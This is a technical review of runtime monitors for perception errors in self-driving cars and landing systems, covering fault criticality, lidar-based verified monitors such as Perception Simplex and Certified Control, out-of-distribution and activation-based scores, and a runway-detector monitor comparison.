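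Most perception errors may do little harm. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) measures a phantom object by the speed the car loses because of it and a missed object by the hardest braking it would demand. If the car in the running example first reacts when the pedestrian is 20 metres away, it must brake at about 4.8 metres per second squared, which is within its limit of 6. At 12 metres it would need about 8, which is beyond that limit. In two public driving datasets, between 65 and 93 per cent of errors fell below the researchers' chosen thresholds. Because the two measures have different units, it is easier to use them to rank errors within a class than to rank one class against another.

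Nascimento and colleagues compared fault classes by counting collisions. Their simulated car had to cross a junction without traffic lights while five vehicles with right of way approached at up to 54 km/h. They ran 18,356 simulations, roughly half of them with false perceptions. Missed objects and blind regions raised the odds of a collision most, and direction errors, phantoms and delays also raised them significantly. Distance errors reduced the gap between vehicles but did not significantly increase collisions.

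This supports putting missed objects first, but the ranking depends on the error sizes the researchers chose. Their longest delay was about 0.58 seconds, and with a longer one, late outputs could have ranked higher. They also studied only one junction, and *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) found that location matters. In its model, a given rate of perception failures does more harm on the open road than at an intersection when speed is high, and less when speed is low.

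Simulations of this kind cannot show how often each fault occurs on real roads. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) tries to include frequency when it ranks shadows, reflections and other visual conditions. It combines national crash records from the United States and Britain with how often each condition appears in driving datasets and the failure rates of a lane-detection system. The combination is sensible, but national crash records mostly involve human drivers, and glare that blinds a person may not mislead a network.

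#### The accident survey and newer data

The survey by Bansal and colleagues is more direct evidence for starting with missed objects, since it concerns fatal crashes under automated control. It includes only four crashes because the others had no public investigation report. The researchers cite 16 further sources on other deaths and say these "seem to follow this pattern", but without investigations that is only an impression. They also warn that what the automated system did in each crash was not necessarily the cause.

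The 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which the system kept reclassifying a pedestrian, also shows that the fault count depends on how the classes are defined. An analyst could file the crash under wrong class, flicker or missed object.

Press reports are a poor substitute for investigations. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents in a database of media reports with the collision reports that companies must file in California. The media data did not show the same rises and falls as the mandatory reports. The comparison covered trends over time, not types of fault, but it is a reason not to estimate the share of missed objects from news stories.

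Larger datasets exist, but they rarely record what a monitor designer needs. Nascimento and colleagues examined crash reports filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, from 2021 to 2025 and found that intersections were among the most frequent locations. A designer can learn little from this about what the perception system got wrong. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) derives classes automatically from recordings instead of defining them in advance. For driving, it used 1,500 dashcam videos from cars with human drivers because no failure logs from autonomous vehicles were publicly available.

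Recent recalls differ from the four fatal crashes. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 because their software did not recognise construction zones and ramp closures. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some had driven past ramp-closure signs. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* describes a November 2026 inquiry into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, mostly after a software update that should have prevented it. A monitor for missed obstacles would probably not have fired in either situation if the lane ahead was clear.

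Another recall is easier to classify by input than by effect. Campbell (2026), in *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*, covers a recall over smoke, which could plausibly cause the system to detect a phantom object, miss a real one, or both.

These recalls suggest that robotaxis need protection against misreading signs and rules as well as missing objects. They do not show that missed objects have become rare, because a recall records a defect that someone noticed, not how often it occurred. Missed objects are still a reasonable class to start with, because they can kill and lidar offers an independent check, but nobody has a reliable figure for their share of the danger.

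### What practitioners report

*An Investigation of Challenges Encountered When Specifying Training Data and Runtime Monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people who work on machine learning for critical systems, mostly in the car industry. *Challenges in Specifying Safety-Critical Systems with AI-Components* (Malleswaran and Dinakaran, 2022) describes the same interviews in more detail, so the two works draw on one small sample.

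Several interviewees said they had no *failure model* for a network, meaning an account of how a fault in one part spreads until the system fails. They could observe the network's inputs and outputs, but not what happened in between. One blamed a supplier that would not disclose the details. This is a practical reason to classify faults by effect, because a monitor that compares the list of objects with lidar needs no access to the network's internal values.

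Five interviewees had trouble choosing what a monitor should measure. A functional safety manager said, "We say confidence, that's really important. But what can actually go wrong here?" Hazard analysis is supposed to answer that question, and a team that starts with the confidence score because it is available has skipped that step. The interviewees also disagreed about what runtime monitoring was for. For some, it meant checking that sensors stayed within their limits, while another used it mainly to collect unusual events for training.

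Timing was clearer because ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, already has a concept for it. The *fault-tolerant time interval* is divided into the time to detect a fault and the time to react. In the condition for the missed pedestrian, *t* includes both times, and at 50 km/h every extra tenth of a second adds 1.4 metres to the distance at which the monitor must fire. The interviewees also said that monitors compete for the car's limited memory and computing power, which can cause delays.

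One interviewee objected that monitors shift all the safety requirements away from the network. Heyn and colleagues recommend dividing the requirements between the network and the monitors, which could also make the monitors simpler and faster. For the missed pedestrian, engineers would set both a maximum miss rate for the network and a minimum detection range for the lidar.

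## How can a monitor be proved to catch a class of fault?

Engineers can prove that a monitor catches a class of fault if they can describe the fault in terms of something a sensor measures and show that a simple program always detects it. *Perception Simplex*, the lidar monitor for missed objects, is a good example because its proof covers the steps from the laser beams hitting an obstacle to the car stopping. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) worked out the geometry of the beams in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*. *Perception Simplex* added the comparison with the network's list of detected objects, the braking and a speed limit.

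### Reducing the task

Engineers have less to prove when a monitor performs a simpler task. Bansal and colleagues therefore leave object types out of their monitor. Including types could even do harm, because detection networks usually decide whether an object exists and what it is in one step. *Verifiable Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, a page from CPSIL, the University of Illinois laboratory behind the design, warns that an error about the type can therefore cause a network to miss the object.

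For height, the monitor only has to check whether an obstacle is well above the car's roof, as a road sign might be. Anything lower counts as blocking the way. The monitor can also ignore whatever is completely hidden behind another obstacle, because a car that avoids a wall also avoids the traffic behind it.

If the monitor overestimates the distance to an obstacle, the car may hit it, whereas an underestimate makes the car brake early. The researchers therefore accept any underestimate and limit overestimates to 10 centimetres plus 5 per cent of the true distance, or 1.6 metres for a pedestrian 30 metres away.

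The monitor then needs only each obstacle's distance and a line on the road that the car must not cross. This line is as wide as the obstacle and is tangent to a circle around the lidar, at the point where the circle just touches the obstacle. A detection counts if it covers at least 75 per cent of the line.

### Finding obstacles in lidar readings

A rotating lidar carries a column of lasers at fixed angles. The roof lidar in Waymo's public dataset has 64 lasers, mounted 2.184 metres above the ground and pointing between 2.4 degrees above the horizontal and 17.6 degrees below it. The lidar returns a column of up to 64 distances for each direction it faces.

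An existing program called Depth Clustering separates road from obstacles in each column:

1. It assumes that the lowest reading is on the road.
2. It computes the slope of the line from each reading to the next one up.
3. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, it marks the upper reading as part of an obstacle.
4. It marks all readings above that one in the same column as obstacle too.

The slope is zero on a flat road and 90 degrees on an upright surface, where one reading lies directly above the other.

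The central proof is essentially as follows. Suppose two neighbouring beams hit an upright obstacle. The slope is 0 degrees on the road, takes an intermediate value between the last road reading and the first hit, and is 90 degrees between the two hits. It therefore goes from 0 to 90 degrees in two steps, at least one of which must be 45 degrees or more. This exceeds the threshold of 10 degrees, so the program finds the obstacle. If only one beam hits, the program still finds the obstacle provided the slope from the last road reading to the hit exceeds 10 degrees.

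This condition is easy to meet for the pedestrian with the cardboard. If the 64 beams were evenly spaced, neighbouring beams would be about 17 centimetres apart at 30 metres, so at least two would hit anything 34 centimetres high. About ten would hit an adult, and the cardboard that confused the network only makes the target larger.

Further results cover measurement errors, leaning surfaces, a change of gradient between the car and the obstacle, and objects that start above the road, such as a car body with 27 centimetres of ground clearance. If each distance is wrong by up to 2 centimetres, two hits 17 centimetres apart still give a slope of at least about 76 degrees.

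### The detectability model

The beams spread out with distance, so a far obstacle must be taller than a near one to be sure of being hit. The exact minimum height jumps up and down as the distance grows, because the beams are separate. Bansal and colleagues draw a straight line above all these jumps and call the result a *detectability model*. The program always finds an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

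*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the program's settings. The line is cautious, so the program also finds many obstacles below it. For the Waymo lidar, the exact minimum height stays under half a metre all the way to 75 metres.

This formula lets a regulator turn a safety rule into a speed limit. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a standard that requires cars to detect everything at least 10 centimetres high. The formula gives the distance at which a particular lidar can detect such objects, and the car's braking ability then determines how fast it may travel.

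### From detection to braking

The decision logic runs whenever the network or the lidar program updates its list. For each obstacle on the lidar list, it does the following:

1. It checks whether an entry on the network's list covers the obstacle. If so, it moves on to the next one.
2. Otherwise, it checks whether the car could hit the obstacle within the time it needs to stop.
3. If so, it brakes.

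The second step calculates the area the obstacle could reach in that time, given its position, speed and maximum acceleration. A collision is possible if this area overlaps the car's planned path. When the obstacle's speed is unknown, the monitor has to assume a high one.

The monitor releases the brakes once the network lists the obstacle, even if the planner then drives into it. Bansal and colleagues defend this choice with the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. Hitting the deer may be better than swerving into other traffic, and the monitor cannot determine which is worse. The choice also keeps the monitor within its fault class, which covers obstacles missing from the network's list but not bad planning decisions about listed ones.

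### The highest safe speed

The guarantee also needs enough room to stop. Let *D* be the distance at which the lidar is sure to find the smallest relevant obstacle, minus a safety margin. At the highest safe speed, this equals the braking distance plus the distance covered during the latency *L*, the time before the brakes act:

*D* = *v*²/(2*a*) + *vL*

Multiplying by 2*a* gives *v*² + 2*aLv* − 2*aD* = 0, whose positive solution is

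*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*

The formula printed in *Perception Simplex* has the final *aL* under the square root, although the paper's own derivation leads to the version above. The misprint makes little difference at very short latencies, but at longer ones the printed formula would give a higher allowable speed for a slower monitor.

In their simulation, Bansal and colleagues use a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared, a latency of 0.01 seconds and the rear of a saloon car, 0.75 metres high, as the obstacle. They get a speed limit of 17.71 metres per second, or 64 km/h, which implies a *D* of about 21 metres. The simulated lidar has a range of 100 metres, but *D* is much shorter because the lidar's 32 beams are spread coarsely over 41 degrees. With the Waymo lidar and obstacles at least half a metre high, *D* could be about 75 metres, and the same brakes and latency would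 allow about 33 metres per second, or 120 km/h.

The latency figure is too low. The researchers measured up to 38.4 milliseconds for obstacle detection and up to 9.8 for the decision logic, so the worst case is about 48 milliseconds instead of 10. Correcting this lowers the speed limit only to about 17.4 metres per second. But the proof depends on the worst case, and at the original limit the extra delay adds 68 centimetres of travel, which exceeds the 10-centimetre safety margin.

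The measurements also cover only computing time, which leaves out the wait for the next lidar scan and the brakes' response time. If the total delay were half a second, the limit would fall to about 14.4 metres per second, or 52 km/h. A car that kept to the original limit would still be travelling at about 41 km/h when it reached the obstacle.

### Tests on recorded and simulated drives

Bansal and colleagues tested the lidar program on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo dataset and counted zero missed obstacles. The table shows how they got that count.

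| Step | Labelled obstacles |
|---|---|
| All labels in the 16 scenes | 98,224 |
| Far enough away for a beam to hit the road first | 93,030 |
| At risk of collision | 7,565 |
| Found, according to the automatic check | 7,402 |
| Apparent misses | 163 |
| Explained by a label larger than the object or out of place | 153 |
| Explained by the program splitting one vehicle into two boxes | 10 |

The explanations are plausible, but the researchers inspected the cases themselves, knowing which answers would support their proof. The dataset also labels an object again in every frame, so there were far fewer than 7,565 separate obstacles. All ten split detections, for instance, involve the same vehicle. Sixteen scenes are too few to show that misses are rare enough for everyday driving.

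The test is still useful because it covers steps that the proof omits, such as grouping readings into separate obstacles. But it counts only misses, so it does not show how often the monitor would brake unnecessarily.

In the simulated test, a stationary vehicle stood in the car's lane. The researchers combined eight starting speeds from 5 to 40 metres per second with ten distances from 10 to 100 metres, and ran each combination ten times in three configurations, for a total of 2,400 runs. In the first configuration, the driving software worked alone. In the second, the car braked from the start, which gave the best possible outcome for safety. In the third, the complete system ran, but the researchers removed the obstacle from the network's output.

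Below the limit of 17.71 metres per second, the third configuration did as well as immediate braking. The car could still collide at these speeds, because at 15 metres per second it needs 15 metres to stop, and no monitor can keep it from hitting an obstacle 10 metres ahead. Above the limit, the third configuration had more collisions than immediate braking, as the formula predicts. Some of the successful stops at these speeds were partly luck, because false detections had made the car brake early.

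The simulation supports the calculation of the speed limit, at least at the three tested speeds below it. It provides little evidence about the assumptions, because every run satisfied the main ones.

### What the guarantee assumes

| Assumption | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| The obstacle is stationary or moving away | A pedestrian can step into the path too late for the car to stop, and an oncoming vehicle uses up part of the stopping distance |
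| The air is clear | Fog, rain, smoke or dust shortens the lidar's range and can produce false readings |
| The obstacle reflects laser light normally | A very dark, mirror-like or transparent surface may give no reading or a misleading one |
| The lidar works | A dead sensor reports no obstacles, so the monitor does not brake |
| A beam hits the road in front of the obstacle | The program has no road reading to compare with, which affects obstacles within 6.7 metres of the Waymo roof lidar |
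| The obstacle is large enough | Low or thin objects can fit between beams; at 21 metres, the simulated lidar needs a width of about 37 centimetres |
| The obstacle's surface is steep enough | The program classifies a ramp of less than 10 degrees as road |
| The unproved steps lose nothing | Noise filtering or grouping could discard readings that the proved step had correctly marked as an obstacle |
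| Data arrive on time | The car starts to brake too late |
| The brakes reach the assumed deceleration | If a wet road halves the deceleration, the simulated car's limit falls from 17.7 to about 12.5 metres per second |

Some of these gaps are easy to narrow. Lower-mounted lidars can cover the area close to the car, for example, and engineers can choose a sensor with finer beams.

Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth of normal and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. For the simulated car, a range of 10 metres in haze would lower the speed limit to about 12 metres per second. In dense fog the range would be 1 metre, but the lowest beam first reaches the road at 3.9 metres. The program would have no road readings, so the proof would not apply at any speed. The monitor also needs a current estimate of the lidar's range, which the researchers leave to other methods.

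The proof by Bansal and colleagues covers only the separation of road from obstacles, not the later steps. Those steps reduce false alarms, so removing them to close the gap in the proof would probably make the car brake unnecessarily more often.

### Moving obstacles

The pedestrian with the cardboard is walking, so strictly speaking the guarantee does not cover them. To include moving obstacles, engineers first have to define safety, since a moving obstacle can hit even a stationary car. In *Collision Avoidance for Mobile Robots with Limited Sensing and Limited Information*, Phan, Yang and colleagues use *passive safety* to mean a guarantee that a robot never collides while it is itself moving. *Passive friendly safety* also requires the robot to leave others enough room to avoid it.

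Passive safety changes the distance calculation only slightly. If an obstacle can approach at a speed of up to *u*, the car needs

*D* = *v*²/(2*a*) + *vL* + *u*(*v*/*a* + *L*)

The last term is the distance the obstacle covers before the car stops. At 50 km/h with a latency of half a second, the total increases from the 23 metres calculated earlier for a stationary obstacle to 27 metres for a pedestrian walking towards the car at 1.5 metres per second, and to 62 metres for an oncoming car at 50 km/h. A good lidar can detect objects at all these distances.

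Movement from the side is a bigger problem. The car takes about 2.8 seconds to stop, during which a pedestrian can walk four metres. To be safe, the monitor would have to brake for any unlisted object within four metres of the car's path. Lidar geometry alone does not distinguish a pedestrian from a lamp post, and a network trained to find road users may not list lamp posts, so the car could brake for street furniture all along the road. Tracking each object's speed would help, but engineers would then have to prove that the tracker works too. Even a working tracker could not rule out that a person standing still will start to walk.

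This problem remains open. In their 2026 follow-up, *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal and colleagues still assume stationary obstacles and working sensors, but they point out that the guarantee also holds for vehicles moving away, which makes it useful on motorways with separated carriageways. Another follow-up, *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023), adapts the detectability model to an air taxi that lands vertically.

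### Making the main controller supply the evidence

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, doubt that a monitor with its own perception can be good enough. They want a monitor to be *verifiable*, *sensitive* enough to prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions, and *tolerant*, meaning it intervenes only when necessary. They argue that a conventional monitor for cars cannot be all three. In snow, for instance, the monitor needs a filter to distinguish snowflakes from obstacles. A good filter is complex and hard to verify, but a crude one may remove a real obstacle, and without a filter the car brakes for snowflakes.

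The proof in *Perception Simplex* assumes clear air, so it does not refute this argument. But Jackson and colleagues accept that a monitor without all three properties can still be useful.

Their solution is to make the main controller show that the road is clear. The controller can use any software it likes, including neural networks, to select lidar readings as evidence. It puts them in a *certificate* together with the action it proposes, such as driving on. The monitor does not interpret the scene. It checks only that:

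- every reading in the certificate lies at or beyond the stopping distance;
- the readings extend across the whole lane and from the bottom to the top of the space the car needs;
- no gap between neighbouring readings exceeds a set limit.

Suppose the largest permitted gap is 20 centimetres in each direction and a box 30 centimetres wide and high stands within the stopping distance. The box is larger than the gaps, so it must block at least one of the beams in the certificate. But each of those beams travelled in a straight line to a point at or beyond the stopping distance, so the box cannot be there. The snow filter may be as complex as its designers like, because it can only leave readings out. If it wrongly removes a real obstacle, it leaves a gap and the monitor stops the car.

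In *Perception Simplex*, the car drives on unless the monitor finds an obstacle, whereas in *Certified Control* it stops unless the controller shows that the road is clear. A black object that absorbs laser light gives the *Perception Simplex* monitor nothing to detect, but in *Certified Control* it leaves a gap in the certificate, so the car stops. A dead lidar would also stop the car in *Certified Control*. Glass could defeat both designs, because a beam can pass through it and return from something behind.

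Jackson and colleagues tested the idea on a one-tenth-scale model car. When they dropped confetti in front of it to simulate snow, the controller filtered out the confetti and the monitor accepted the certificate. They then used plastic cables to simulate fallen branches and altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered them out. The monitor rejected the certificate because of the gap this left.

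The monitor has 32 lines of code and the controller has 2,162. However, 2,064 of the controller's lines belong to two general-purpose libraries, so the difference in newly written code is smaller. Engineers verifying the snow filter would still have to verify the library code it uses.

The design has weaknesses. The lidar has to sign its readings so that a faulty controller cannot invent or alter them. The researchers had not implemented this, but they estimate that signing and checking 100 readings would take about 1.4 milliseconds. The monitor cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it stops the car on a clear road if a bug prevents the controller from producing a valid certificate. The lidar certificate shows that a certain space is clear, but not that this space is the lane ahead. The researchers propose a separate camera certificate to show that, but they have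 not formally verified it.

The method is also harder to add to a finished car than a separate lidar monitor, because engineers have to change the main controller. It may be impossible to use with a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands, because such a network doesn't produce an explicit reason for each action.

### Proving the program and proving the condition

Jackson and colleagues needed two proofs. The first shows that the program correctly computes the checks in its specification. They wrote this proof by hand, working through the code step by step. The second shows that a certificate passing these checks rules out an obstacle of the stated size. They proved its central lemma by hand and also used Z3, an automated solver, to check the lemma for rows of up to 100 readings.

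Both proofs are necessary, because a monitor can miss the fault if its condition is wrong or if the program computes that condition incorrectly. *Perception Simplex* concentrates on the condition. Its proofs concern the equations for separating road from obstacles, not the C++ program that implements them.

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, concentrate on the first. Their method, the Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment (FAME), generates monitors from written requirements. Engineers express a requirement in *signal temporal logic*, a notation for rules about measurements that change over time. One example is

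G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) ⇒ F[0, 0.1](conf > 0.8))

G means "always" and F[0, 0.1] means "at some point in the next 0.1 seconds". The rule requires that whenever a pedestrian is within 30 metres, the network's confidence exceeds 0.8 at some point within the next 0.1 seconds. A tool turns such rules into a small program, which Yang and Wang check by comparing its results with a separate evaluation of recorded data. This is good testing, but it is not a proof.

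They tried a similar rule on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. For any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres, the network's confidence had to be above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames. In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms. In 100 difficult ones, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of the failures. The monitor's computing time was less than 0.1 per cent of the network's.

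In the other two cases, the network labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. The rule did not cover this error, so the monitor correctly found no violation. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a new rule that the network must never label a pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can check that rule because it has the true label of every object. A monitor on a real road lacks these labels, so the new rule does not solve the problem.

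The detection rate of 29 out of 31 is also less impressive than it looks, because Yang and Wang counted a failure when the network's output broke the same rule that the monitor checks. The result mainly shows that the monitor can evaluate its rule, and is little evidence that the rule covers most dangerous errors.

The network never lists the pedestrian with the cardboard, so the rule has no object to apply to. The monitor can detect when a pedestrian it has been tracking disappears from the list, as it did in one test with low sun, which makes it useful against flicker. To catch a person the network has never detected, it would need independent information such as lidar readings.

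### Newer proofs for cameras and learned controllers

Engineers can prove properties of camera images when they know exactly what the camera is pointed at. *Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) calculates guaranteed bounds on a camera's position and orientation from an image of a target whose geometry is known. These bounds could support a monitor for position errors, for instance during an approach to a landing site with standard markings. The method does not help with missed pedestrians, because pedestrians have no fixed shape.

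*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) presents a monitor for learned controllers. A neural certificate is a trained function that implies safety if it satisfies certain mathematical conditions. These conditions are hard to prove for every possible state, so the monitor checks them during operation, and only for the states the system could reach soon. In a simulated satellite rendezvous, the monitor detected violations with little extra computation. But like Simplex, the method relies on the measured state, so it cannot react to an obstacle the perception system has missed.

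*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes writing requirements directly for camera images. A trained encoder turns each image into a list of numbers. The monitor classifies the system as near an obstacle if the numbers for the current image are close to those for a reference image of that obstacle. A program can check this condition exactly, but engineers would still have to prove that similar numbers mean a nearby obstacle, which depends on the trained encoder.

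## How are faults detected when no proof is available?

A proof requires a description of the fault in terms of sensor measurements, and for many faults nobody has such a description. The monitor instead uses a *score*, a number that tends to be higher when something is wrong, and fires when the score passes a threshold. Engineers usually set the threshold using recorded data, based on how many false alarms they can accept. Scoring methods measure different things, so they suit different classes of fault.

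| Method | What it measures | Faults it suits | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution score | How much the input differs from the training data | Errors due to fog, noise or a damaged camera | Errors on ordinary images |
| Check on internal activations | Whether the network's internal values resemble those on images it handled correctly | Wrong class, wrong position | Objects with no entry on the list |
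| Uncertainty estimate | How much the answer varies between similar networks or repeated runs | Wrong position, wrong class | Errors that all the runs share |
| Trained error detector | Resemblance to inputs on which the network failed before | Missed objects | New kinds of failure |
| Consistency rule | Changes from one output to the next | Flicker | Objects the network never detected |
| Sensor cross-check | Disagreement between sensors | Missed objects, phantoms, wrong position | Faults that affect several sensors alike |

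### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

A common out-of-distribution score is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of data, relative to the cloud's spread in that direction. Engineers run the network on its training images and record the values in one of its last layers. They then compute the mean *μ* of these values and the covariance matrix *Σ*, which describes how much each value varies and how the values vary together. A new image with values *f* gets the score

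*D*² = (*f* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*)

Suppose the layer has only two values, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a correlation of 0.8, so that they usually rise and fall together. The formula becomes

*D*² = (*f*₁² − 1.6 *f*₁*f*₂ + *f*₂²) / 0.36

An image with the values 2 and 2 scores 4.4, while one with 2 and −2 scores 40. The second scores higher because training images rarely combined a high value with a low one, although both points are the same ordinary distance from the centre. If the values follow a normal distribution, 1 per cent of the training images score above 9.2. A monitor with that threshold accepts the first image and rejects the second. At ten images a second, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate means one false alarm every ten seconds on average.

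Simpler scores use properties of the image itself. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes monitors for a network that inspects photographs of welds in a Renault plant. To set the monitors' limits, Kaakai and Raffi altered the brightness and blur of test images and noted where the network's performance dropped sharply. LNE, an independent testing body, evaluated the monitors on 11,000 images. The monitors caught 90 to 100 per cent of the clearly disturbed images, depending on the type of disturbance, but 21 to 32 per cent of their alarms were for images with little or no disturbance. LNE counted disturbed images rather than misjudged welds, so the test does not show how many of the network's errors the monitors would catch.

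### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

The same gap affects much of the research on monitors. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should reject wrong outputs, and that researchers test it on unfamiliar inputs only because they assume those are the inputs the network gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues call the set of inputs that a network handles correctly its *model scope*, which can include unfamiliar images and leave out familiar ones.

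They also point out that nobody can say exactly when an input becomes unfamiliar. When they brightened a set of test images step by step, a network's accuracy fell from 94 per cent to 80, then 55, then 38. No step marks an obvious boundary, and a monitor that rejected all the images at the 80 per cent step would discard four correct answers for every error it prevented.

To measure the difference, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which was possible because they knew the origin of every image. They paired each of three sets of familiar images with nine unfamiliar sets: three showing new kinds of object, three containing distorted images and three containing images altered to fool the network. Testing two network designs on each pair gave 54 scenarios. Even with new kinds of object, which the network cannot classify correctly, the perfect detector typically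 missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors, because these occurred on familiar images. It missed more in the other scenarios, where it also rejected many correct answers.

These figures probably overstate how well the detector would work in practice, because unfamiliar images are much more common in such tests than on most roads. Suppose a network is wrong on 5 per cent of familiar images and on every unfamiliar one. A perfect out-of-distribution detector would catch 95 per cent of the errors if half the images were unfamiliar, but only 17 per cent if one image in 100 were.

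Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking changed when they scored the monitors on errors caught instead of unfamiliar images caught. A developer who picks the monitor with the best score on an out-of-distribution benchmark may therefore miss the one that catches the most errors. The experiments used only small images and image classifiers, but the argument does not depend on the task.

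In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about control. They trained a small network to balance a pole on a cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass in the simulation. Many of the resulting movements were very unlike those in training, yet the network often kept the pole upright.

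### Checks on internal activations

A monitor can detect the network's errors more directly by examining what the network computed from the image. A *box monitor* does this with simple arithmetic. Engineers record the network's internal values for many detections, sort them into clusters and draw a box around each cluster, defined by the minimum and maximum of each value. During operation, the monitor rejects a detection if its values do not fit in any box.

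The boxes should be built only from correct detections, since a single misclassified training image can enlarge a box greatly. In experiments by Guérin and colleagues, leaving out such images raised the average share of errors caught from 75 to 77 per cent and barely changed the share of rejections that were justified. A monitor of this type can only examine detections the network produces, so it is better suited to objects detected in the wrong place than to missed ones.

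Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, study a network that locates the corners of a runway and try to make its internal values meaningful to a person. They break these values down into 512 recurring patterns. Some patterns respond to runway edges and markings, and others to the look of a particular simulator or satellite source. A simple formula then adds up evidence from the patterns present in an image. It rejects the image by default, and each pattern can only count towards accepting it.

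With just 34 patterns, the monitor scored 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The images it had to reject were crops with all four corners of the runway outside the frame, so the result shows that it can detect that the runway is missing, which is easier than detecting that the network has put a corner in the wrong place. A related measure also gives reason for caution, because it barely changed with the network's accuracy. The network, with a typical error of 1.9 pixels, relied on meaningful patterns for 82 per cent of its output, and a version with a typical error of 3.2 pixels did so for 80 per cent.

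### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues compared three types of monitor on their runway network, a small object detector. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, all within the design domain, validated it on 1,458 images of five other runways, and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 more. They counted the network as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, reported one that was not there, or drew a box that overlapped the true one by less than 70 per cent (the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together).

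The monitors worked as follows:

- The *domain monitor* checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude lay within the ranges for a normal landing.
- The *image monitor* measured brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the number of edges, and rejected images with a value at the extremes of the training data.
- The *box monitor* checked the network's internal values for each detection.

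The table gives their results in per cent. The middle columns are shares of all test images and correspond to what Dario and colleagues call safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. The last column can be calculated from the others.

| Monitors | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Correct but rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
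| Domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Image | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Box | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| Domain and image | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Domain and box | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6 |
| Image and box | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 18.0 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Together, the monitors rejected about half of the images the network got wrong. Dario and colleagues conclude that the three types complement each other, because the combined gain (9.7 per cent) is close to the sum of the separate gains (12.7 per cent).

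The last column is less encouraging, because the three monitors together removed 48 per cent of the errors but rejected 41 per cent of all images. Rejecting that many images at random would have removed 41 per cent of the errors. Only the box monitor was clearly better than chance at picking out errors, while the domain and image monitors were barely better. Combining monitors that reject images at random would also catch more errors than using one alone, so the combined gain is weak evidence that these monitors catch different faults.

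This comparison is partly unfair to the domain monitor. It is meant to keep the network within the conditions for which engineers have evidence, and a correct answer outside them may be luck. The researchers themselves consider the number of false alarms too high for safety-critical use.

In a second experiment, they added brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and noise to the test images, each at three strengths. The image monitor caught far more errors than before. In the densest fog, the network was wrong on 29.3 per cent of images. The monitor rejected nearly all of these, but also nearly all the images the network had handled correctly. With the strongest noise it rejected every image, which was reasonable because the network was wrong on 82 per cent of them.

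With medium frosted blur, which imitates a frosted lens, the network failed on 38.6 per cent of images, and the image monitor caught less than a sixth of these failures. The box monitor did worse than the image monitor on most of the altered images. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6 per cent of images, and the box monitor caught errors on only 4.7 per cent of all images. A developer could use an image monitor to detect degraded camera images and a box monitor to detect errors on clear ones, but this experiment doesn't support relying on either to catch most errors.

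### Uncertainty estimates and conformal prediction

Another approach measures how much the network's answer varies. In an *ensemble*, several separately trained networks process the same image, and wide disagreement between them counts as uncertainty. *Monte Carlo dropout* does something similar by running one network several times with random parts switched off. Both methods multiply the computing time, and both fail when all the runs make the same error, as they may if no training image showed a pedestrian carrying cardboard.

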